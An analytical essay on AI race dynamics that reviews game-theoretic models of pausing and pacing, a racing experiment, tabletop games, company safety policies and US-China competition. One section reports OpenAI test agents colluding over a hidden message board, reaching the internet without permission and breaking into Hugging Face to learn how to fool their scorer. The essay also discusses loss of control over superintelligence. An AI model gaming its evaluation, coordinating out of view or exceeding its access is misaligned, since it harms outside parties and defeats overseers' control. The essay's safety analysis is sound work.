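In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model from May 2026, two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe, but is less likely to win.

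The formulas in the paper's appendix show how bad a catastrophe has to be before states pause. One case is a race between two evenly matched states, where the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
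- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Roussel and colleagues call the middle case a world of trust. It has the same structure as the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although the two papers derive it differently. If the technology is more uncertain, a sprint is less likely to decide the contest, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

States of unequal strength can end up in a fourth situation, which the paper calls subversion. Suppose the stronger state would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as victory is good, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it. The stronger state's caution alone does not produce a moratorium, so an agreement would have to give the weaker state some other reason to join.

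Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely, citing growing concern among experts and the public and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence is indirect, because a government can found an institute to study a danger and still think that losing to its rival would be worse. In the model, a moratorium depends on how the two governments rank those outcomes, and opinion polls and open letters are only partial evidence of that ranking.

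### Why the models disagree

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do competitors choose? | All the time | At the end of the race | Once |
| What happens if one holds back? | The rival sees this and can respond | The rival deploys anyway | The rival may pause or race |
| What does the loser keep? | Its continuing profits | Almost nothing | Anything from nothing to as much as the winner |
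| What does a greater danger do? | Favours restraint | Does not discourage deployment | Favours restraint |

Much of the disagreement is about whether one side can win the race for good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm can. A firm that cheats gains a lead and higher profits, but its rival can still retaliate. If a lead in AI could become decisive, the rival might have no chance to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation would no longer sustain pacing. Their model also gives every firm the same top speed, so a lead cannot grow by itself, as it might under recursive self-improvement. Restraint based on threats is therefore most plausible while all the competitors expect to stay in business. Tan's model fits a situation in which one side believes it is about to win or lose for good.

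Tan agrees that changing the prize would help. In the example with the smaller disaster, the suicide region would disappear if the loser got about 44% of the prize. A liability could also deter early deployment if a developer had to put up the money in advance and would lose it by deploying without a safety certificate. But to match the full social cost, the sum would have to be twice the loss that a disaster causes each side. In the example that is 400, eight times the value of the prize, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay the sum required for a global disaster.

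### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

The threat to resume racing works only if firms find out about cheating. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it releases the AI model it has built. A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the safe pace. By the time the rival notices, the cheating firm has a lead that retaliation cannot remove.

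Pacing can survive a longer delay when the hazard is higher. With the growth rates used above, the limit is about six months if the hazard is 5.5% a year, about a year at 6%, and about 5.8 years at 10%. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when firms only slightly prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

AI companies do have capabilities that their rivals cannot fully see. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, but did not say how many months of progress the gap represented, a number needed to apply the model.

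The gap may also widen even if no one cheats. According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some employees favour this because they doubt that anyone can release the models safely. But each company would then lose its main way of seeing how far the others had got. A company that withheld its models for safety could therefore make its rivals more suspicious and restraint harder to sustain.

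Real internal models differ from those in the extension in two ways, which have opposite effects on the temptation to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model earns nothing until its release, but companies can use such models for research, which makes a secret lead more valuable. The extension also treats a hidden model as harmless until its release. Yet Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to unreleased models. A company that races in secret therefore puts itself in danger sooner than the extension assumes, which should make cheating somewhat less tempting.

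Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, could work inside the companies and track that progress.

### When information helps and when it hurts

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms can respond to a rival's caution with their own, and seeing a rival's progress makes a promise to slow down believable. This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that a race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, but teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond to each other's caution.

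Even news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop for good but learn only after a random delay that their rival has stopped. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be unwilling ever to stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are willing to stop. With somewhat more trust, they may either stop together or race until disaster. With more trust still, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is likely to keep racing, so two willing firms are less likely to race until disaster.

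Faster news has a mixed effect. One of the paper's examples is a race so dangerous that disaster would come after a year on average, if the model's unit of time is a year. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, neither ever stops. Each would rather keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped, and because both wait, the news never comes.
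- If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

A slight improvement in monitoring could make matters worse, while a large one would help. The figures come from an artificial example, but companies could realistically be tempted to wait for proof that others have slowed down. Anthropic's promise to slow down if others verifiably do so depends on such proof. If every company made the same promise, one would still have to slow down first, or all would have to do so together.

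Tan adds that, near the end of a race, a company that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing if it learns that its rival is about to deploy. An inspector might reduce this danger by confirming that each company is keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how close any of them is to a breakthrough.

### What an outside body could add

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, companies gain by racing even when they trust one another completely, so a body that wanted them to slow down would need the power to force them. In the middle region, companies already prefer joint restraint, and the fear that rivals would resume racing could largely replace punishment. A body without the power to fine companies or shut them down could still be useful there.

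An outside authority could name a day on which everyone moves to the safe pace, so that nobody has to go first. Companies may not need much persuasion to join. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader tries the safe pace until its rival catches up, then goes back to racing because the rival never slowed down. The leader ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along. If companies' real losses from a failed attempt were this small, a credible assurance that most rivals would join might be enough to move them from the equilibrium where everyone races to the one where everyone keeps to the safe pace.

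An outside authority could also say where the safety threshold is. Both firms in the model can see the threshold and agree on it, but real companies have no shared measure. A company that honestly believed its newest system was safe might press ahead, and its rivals might mistake this for cheating. Even a rough limit that everybody accepted would make it easier to tell a disagreement about safety from a broken promise.

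An outside authority could also stop a mistake from restarting the race. Under the simplest threat in the model, a single departure from the safe pace sets off a race that never ends. Firms in the main model observe each other perfectly, so they never retaliate by mistake, but real companies would have to act on rumours, leaks and ambiguous test results. An authority that all of them trusted could investigate a suspected breach before anyone retaliated, and give a company that had gone too fast a way to return to the agreed pace.

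## Does competition make AI development less safe in practice?

The models described so far show how competition could make developers careless. Finding out whether it has done so is harder, because nobody can rerun the last five years with a single AI company. A company may also take a risk for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as not knowing about the danger or wanting revenue sooner, as a monopolist would. The first step of the argument therefore needs evidence that a developer was careless and that it would have been more careful without a rival.

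### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a simulated technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 players.

1. In each round, both players choose at the same time between a Safe move, which takes them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which takes them 1.5.
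2. Unsafe moves also pay more. Two Safe moves earn 1 unit each, and two Unsafe moves earn 2 each. If the players choose differently, the Unsafe one earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, there is a 20% chance that it ends.
4. The player with more steps wins 100 units, worth £2. If the players are level, each gets 50.
5. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser runs no such risk.

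Under these rules, a player in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, would receive the following average payoffs. The last column shows what players did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who makes none | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
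| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones, but a player can win the whole prize at little risk with a single Unsafe move. When the maximum risk is 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10% group, whose members did make more Unsafe moves. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the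 differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The paper's main conclusions therefore come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing how people had played. The clearest pattern is that players followed their rivals. After a rival made an Unsafe move, a player's odds of making one in the next round were about 1.8 times what they would otherwise have been (coefficient 0.607), which would raise an even chance to about 65%. This estimate is for a player who had moved safely in the previous round and was in an average position.

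The kind of analysis the researchers preregistered shows a weaker link. The odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and those differences may explain part of what looks like copying.

The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis of race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to move unsafely. In a fuller analysis, players who were behind made more Unsafe moves than those ahead after a round in which both sides had been careful. That result was statistically significant when the researchers controlled for each player's opening move (p = 0.048), but not when they didn't (p = 0.113). When the player's own last move had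 been Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with more Unsafe moves from players who were ahead.

The researchers also simulated a population of players with four simple strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only equilibrium was for everyone to start with a Safe move and then copy their rival, which resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the simulation best matched the real players when the simulated players chose strategies almost at random, so it does little to explain why people behaved as they did.

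None of this can show that competition itself made the players reckless, because every player had a rival, and nobody knows how often the same people would have moved unsafely alone. Unsafe moves paid more in every round, so even a player who didn't care about beating anyone had a reason to make them. An Unsafe move also endangered only the player who made it, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns shared harm. Finally, the players were individuals competing for £2 who saw each other's every move, while a company has investors, lawyers and a reputation, and can seldom see how carefully its rivals work.

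The experiment is therefore weak evidence that competition makes companies or states less safe. It is somewhat better evidence that people in a race respond to one another's carelessness. The Future of Life Institute funded part of the work, but the researchers reported their failed predictions plainly.

### Simulated races between companies and states

Role-playing games come closer to the real contest but are much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing the United States and China and two playing technology companies. Each turn represented about two years. In a turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research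 effort among projects, openly or in secret. If a team built an AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll helped determine whether it was safe.

In games where all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Company teams spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, then neglected it themselves until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy its most advanced AI the option to wait, but no team ever delayed that final deployment because of safety concerns. In some games, players agreed to pause earlier, and those games often ended better. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

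The players knew of the danger. In at least 10 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many members worry about AI. If these people still pressed ahead, knowing about a risk may not be enough to make people stop.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the game's rules encouraged teams to behave this way. Teams had victory conditions, and the designers had set up the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The game also had a last turn, after which a disaster had no effect on players beyond a gloomy ending to the story. The three facilitators who reported these patterns had also designed the game, decided the results of many moves by their own judgement, and written the paper with a colleague. They had written records of only 17 of the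 43 games. They disclosed most of this and recommended that other teams build their own games. The games are useful for finding ways a race could go wrong, but they are very weak evidence of how often real companies cut corners.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies' own rules are better evidence, because real developers wrote them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the dangers the company tests for and the safeguards it requires. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy,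 once had a similar clause that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without comparable protection.

The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for a single company. If an equally dangerous model is already on the market, a second one adds less danger than the first did, so a company that holds back loses customers for little safety benefit. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the rival limits how much it would relax its safeguards, but if the rival is reckless, OpenAI could keep that promise and still act recklessly.

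In February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Time, the new policy still committed the company to delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Under this policy, precaution depends on having a lead, much as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when all the teams know one another's skill.

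OpenAI's clause may not last. In August 2026 the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was rewriting the framework, and it promised a broader version that would cover training as well as release. Most of the existing document dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The 2025 wording therefore shows what OpenAI wanted to be free to do at the time, but it is a poor guide to the company's current rules.

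These documents are strong evidence that companies consider their rivals when deciding what safety promises to make. The clauses are weak evidence that competition has lowered actual safeguards, because a company can reserve a right and never use it. Anthropic's policy change is stronger evidence, since it was a real decision and a senior executive explained it by pointing to competitors. Competitors can be a convenient excuse, but a company that sells itself on safety had little to gain from publicly dropping a safety promise.

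### Shortened tests

Journalists have reported that OpenAI shortened its safety testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

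OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is plausible, and the number of days is a crude measure of how thorough a test is. The sources were anonymous, and both reports concern one company and models that are now old. Still, the second report quotes people inside a real race saying that a particular precaution shrank because of rivals, which is evidence the experiment and the games lack. It is moderate evidence for the first step of the argument, and would be much stronger if companies published how long they test each model.

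General complaints about competitive pressure are easier to find than specific examples, but they are weaker evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said much the same. Both texts come from people who know the industry from the inside, but neither gives an example of a skipped test or a rushed release. Such statements are good evidence of what people in the industry believe, but they can't show how much less careful that belief has made anyone.

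### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure at a frontier developer occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable.

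OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Unintended flaws in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal software store that OpenAI ran for them, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

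This evidence concerns the agents' motives, while the race argument is about the company's. METR was studying the agents' behaviour, and the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The inquiry could hardly have found out whether managers were in a hurry.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, blaming an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time without giving up, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Training had made matters worse by sometimes rewarding agents for breaking out of their assigned tasks. OpenAI did not list haste as a cause, though a company has an obvious interest in describing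 its failure as technical.

The dates in the same report leave more room for suspicion.

- **By 26 May**, agents in training had used a flaw in the software store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and going online without permission.
- **On 27 June**, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
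- **On 4 July**, the agents' traffic made the software store crash. The next day, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline.
- **On 7 July**, after two days of repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **On 8 July**, agents found a new way to leave each other messages.
- **Between 11 and 13 July**, they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

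Restarting the tests after two days looks hasty now, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not yet understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. If that is true, they could have made the same decision without a deadline or rival in mind. The test was also safety work, since OpenAI runs ExploitGym to find out before release how dangerous a model could be. A company that cared only about speed might have skipped it.

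The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring are slightly stronger evidence that competition makes development less safe. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. The monitoring it now requires uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company in a race has a reason to save that computing power for better models, but so does any company that pays for its own chips. OpenAI said it had thought these runs were less risky, and that may be the whole explanation.

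Amodei warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That pattern doesn't show whether commercial pressure was the cause. Such pressure could have led companies to neglect containment, but they might also have run into the same technical problem because they train similar models in similar ways.

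The attack is therefore strong evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own agents, and that staff had warnings they did not act on. Nothing that METR or OpenAI has published ties the attack to competition. To show a link, an investigator would need evidence about the decisions people made, such as a launch date that ruled out a longer stop, or an engineer who asked for more time and did not get it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not even released the instructions it gave the agents.

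### Pauses and other costly precautions

OpenAI's response is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It cited both the attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's framework.

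OpenAI paused even though its rivals did not. Axios reported that Anthropic maintained its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

OpenAI had also halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it, on 25 July. When it announced the wider changes on 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still on hold until they could meet the new security standards.

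The August pause is good evidence against the strongest version of the third step, that no developer can risk stopping unless the others do, because OpenAI stopped without any assurance that they would. It is much weaker evidence that a company would stop for long. The pause lasted two weeks and covered only part of the company's training, and OpenAI continued smaller runs while the largest stayed on hold. It also came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another firm. By then the company faced a danger to itself as well as to the public, so even a company with no concern for anyone else would have had reasons to review its security. A harder test would be whether a company gave up something its customers pay for before anything had gone wrong.

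Competition can even motivate safety work. When OpenAI announced the August changes, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said it was urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If a rival may soon have agents that can break into well-defended networks, a company needs better defences whether or not it slows its own research.

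### What customers reward

If customers pay for safety, competition should produce more of it. Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others have to match it. Anthropic has succeeded commercially, but its models are also among the most capable available, and nobody has measured how many customers chose it for safety rather than performance. Its success is therefore good evidence that safety work doesn't have to ruin a company, but only weak evidence that it attracts customers.

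There is firmer evidence that companies protect their products better than their research. OpenAI's agents ran without many of the safeguards that customers get. After the attack, the company tested how often its models tried to break into systems outside their task, and found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could cut this tendency by a factor of more than 100. It also ran the automatic reviewer from Codex, its coding product, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are the company's own early experiments, but they suggest that OpenAI already had tools that could have reduced the danger and had not applied them to the agents it was testing.

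Some of this was deliberate, since a test of how dangerous a model can be has to leave some safeguards off. But it also fits what customers can see. A business that buys a coding agent will notice if the agent deletes its files, and may switch to a competitor. It can't observe an unreleased model in a research cluster in the same way. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked, so the customers who could have punished it by leaving had lost nothing.

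## Is the race between states a different problem?

A court can make a careless company pay damages, a regulator can stop its tests, and a legislature can bind it and all its rivals at the same time. If Congress and the president agreed, they could end a race among American companies. Nobody has that power over the United States and China, and a treaty between them would last only as long as each thought it worth keeping.

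States also fear a different kind of loss than companies do. When a company loses a race, its investors lose money, but a government that loses one may fear for its country's independence. Katzke and Futerman show in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) how this fear could lead a government to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, while believing that it might kill everyone. In their example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so they take the smaller risk and build.

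The example takes the 20% as given, but an agreement might lower it. Below 10%, the officials would do better to hold back, even though they still couldn't be sure of China. They would also hold back at 20% if they thought domination was less than about 44% as bad as extinction and China was as likely as they were to lose control.

Governments can also hide more than companies can. A company eventually has to sell its models, which lets rivals test them, but an army doesn't have to sell its own. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps points out that AI progress is less visible than a missile count because it lies in data, code and private computer clusters. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*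 (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that hackers might already be inside one side's systems without its knowledge. Two countries could then go to war, each expecting to win.

### Chips and the security dilemma

A security dilemma is worst when neither state can tell whether the other is taking precautions or preparing to attack. The difference is very hard to see with AI because the same chips can serve hospitals, software firms and armies. The dispute between the United States and China over chips shows how the two states alarm each other.

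1. **The United States restricts chips.** Since 2022 it has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep them from the Chinese military.
2. **China looks for ways round the restrictions.** It is building its own chip industry, and its AI companies win users abroad with cheap models that anyone can download. American officials also accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.
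3. **Chinese progress alarms Americans.** In July 2026 Anthropic urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it claimed was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the country needed more open models of its own to counter China's.
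4. **American reactions alarm China.** Chinese officials accuse the United States of suppressing their companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". When Dario Amodei argued in September for keeping the chip restrictions while cooperating with China on safety, the Chinese foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In November the United States extended its controls to data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power.

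People on each side can honestly describe each of their own steps as defensive. But these steps aren't automatic. The United States has loosened its controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the country has not raced consistently.

Not all of the fear comes from misunderstanding. In a pure security dilemma, both states want only to be safe. But the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance", and Chinese officials can understand that correctly and still find it threatening.

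### How far behind is China?

Both countries' choices depend on the size of the American lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. The research group Epoch AI used its own index and found an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026.

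Other tests produce different estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. But a small difference in average scores can hide a large one on the hardest tasks.

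The gap between open and closed models roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. This comparison leaves out unreleased models, such as those at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the American lead is probably longer than three months. However, outsiders don't know what unreleased models Chinese companies or either country's armed forces have.

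The lead could also change quickly. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called it "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A narrow gap is worrying because close races are especially dangerous in several of the formal models.

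### The case for racing

Some people who know these dangers still think the United States should race. *Against Racing to AGI* traces their view to four assumptions: that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's safety depends on who controls it first, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will be.

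If all four are true, the case is hard to dismiss. An authoritarian government with such an advantage could make its rule permanent at home and extend it abroad, using surveillance that no opposition could escape. A democracy that had held back for safety would have lost its freedom, perhaps without becoming any safer, since its rival would have built the dangerous system anyway.

A lead might also make the technology safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. It could then set up international safety rules from a position of strength. A country only just ahead can't pause without risking its lead. The Armstrong model supports this point.

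But if the United States is three months ahead, it can stop for only three months before China catches up. Aschenbrenner's argument supports a longer lead, which a country can get by slowing its rival as well as by hurrying. Chip controls can lengthen the American lead without making any American developer less careful. Amodei's position in September was close to this. However, the controls also worsen the security dilemma, which makes it harder to agree on anything with China.

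Kreps defends speed for another reason. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, because uncertain governments tend to assume the worst. Faster progress would shorten that period. AGI might then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise.

Her argument depends on rivals being able to see roughly how much progress each has made, and a race gives them reasons to hide that progress. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period may be short even if no one speeds up. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because developers who hurry cut corners.

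### Do the reasons for racing make it more dangerous?

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind racing but argue that they count against it. Suppose superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care above all about survival. China would then have a strong reason to attack an American project before it was finished.

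The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was coming, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. If China did not understand, the argument goes, the United States would have no reason to race. The project is unlikely to stay secret, because it needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

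The same assumptions make a loss of control worse. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. To stay ahead of every rival, it would also have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

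The argument about war is incomplete because the United States could have a reason to race even if the Chinese government did not know what superintelligence could do. Chinese companies might build it for profit, and their government might discover its military value only afterwards. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they suspect that officials will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

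The argument about democracy gives a good reason to doubt that an American victory would keep Americans free, but someone could accept that risk and still think a Chinese victory would be worse.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against a race for total domination but much weaker against the ordinary effort to stay ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes total domination from an advantage that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as much better drones or a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure. A state would have good reason to want such an advantage, and its rival would have less reason to risk nuclear war to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and in 2024 they described this as the dominant aim in American politics.

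If rushing to build superintelligence is as dangerous as they think, the race is what they call a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side does best by making the same choice as the other. The numbers below are adapted from their example.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

With these payoffs, the United States is better off holding back if it thinks the chance that China will too is more than 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But in this example, being left behind is only slightly worse than racing together. If being left behind were worth −50 instead of 0, the United States would need to be more than 86% sure that China would hold back. Supporters of racing think being left behind would be a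 catastrophe, so they have reason to demand much better checks.

*Against Racing to AGI* gives further reasons why a race could go badly. Supporters of racing often expect technical research to make AI safe by making it do what its developers intend. Success would prevent AI from seizing power against the developers' wishes, but it would not prevent them from misusing it, or a frightened rival from starting a war. Racing also hampers the research. If it doubles the pace of progress, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it.

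For such reasons, the paper lowers the value of both states racing from 2 to 1 in its example, where joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4 and being left behind 0. A state still does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. Restraint becomes a sensible response to restraint only if the value of racing alone falls below 3.

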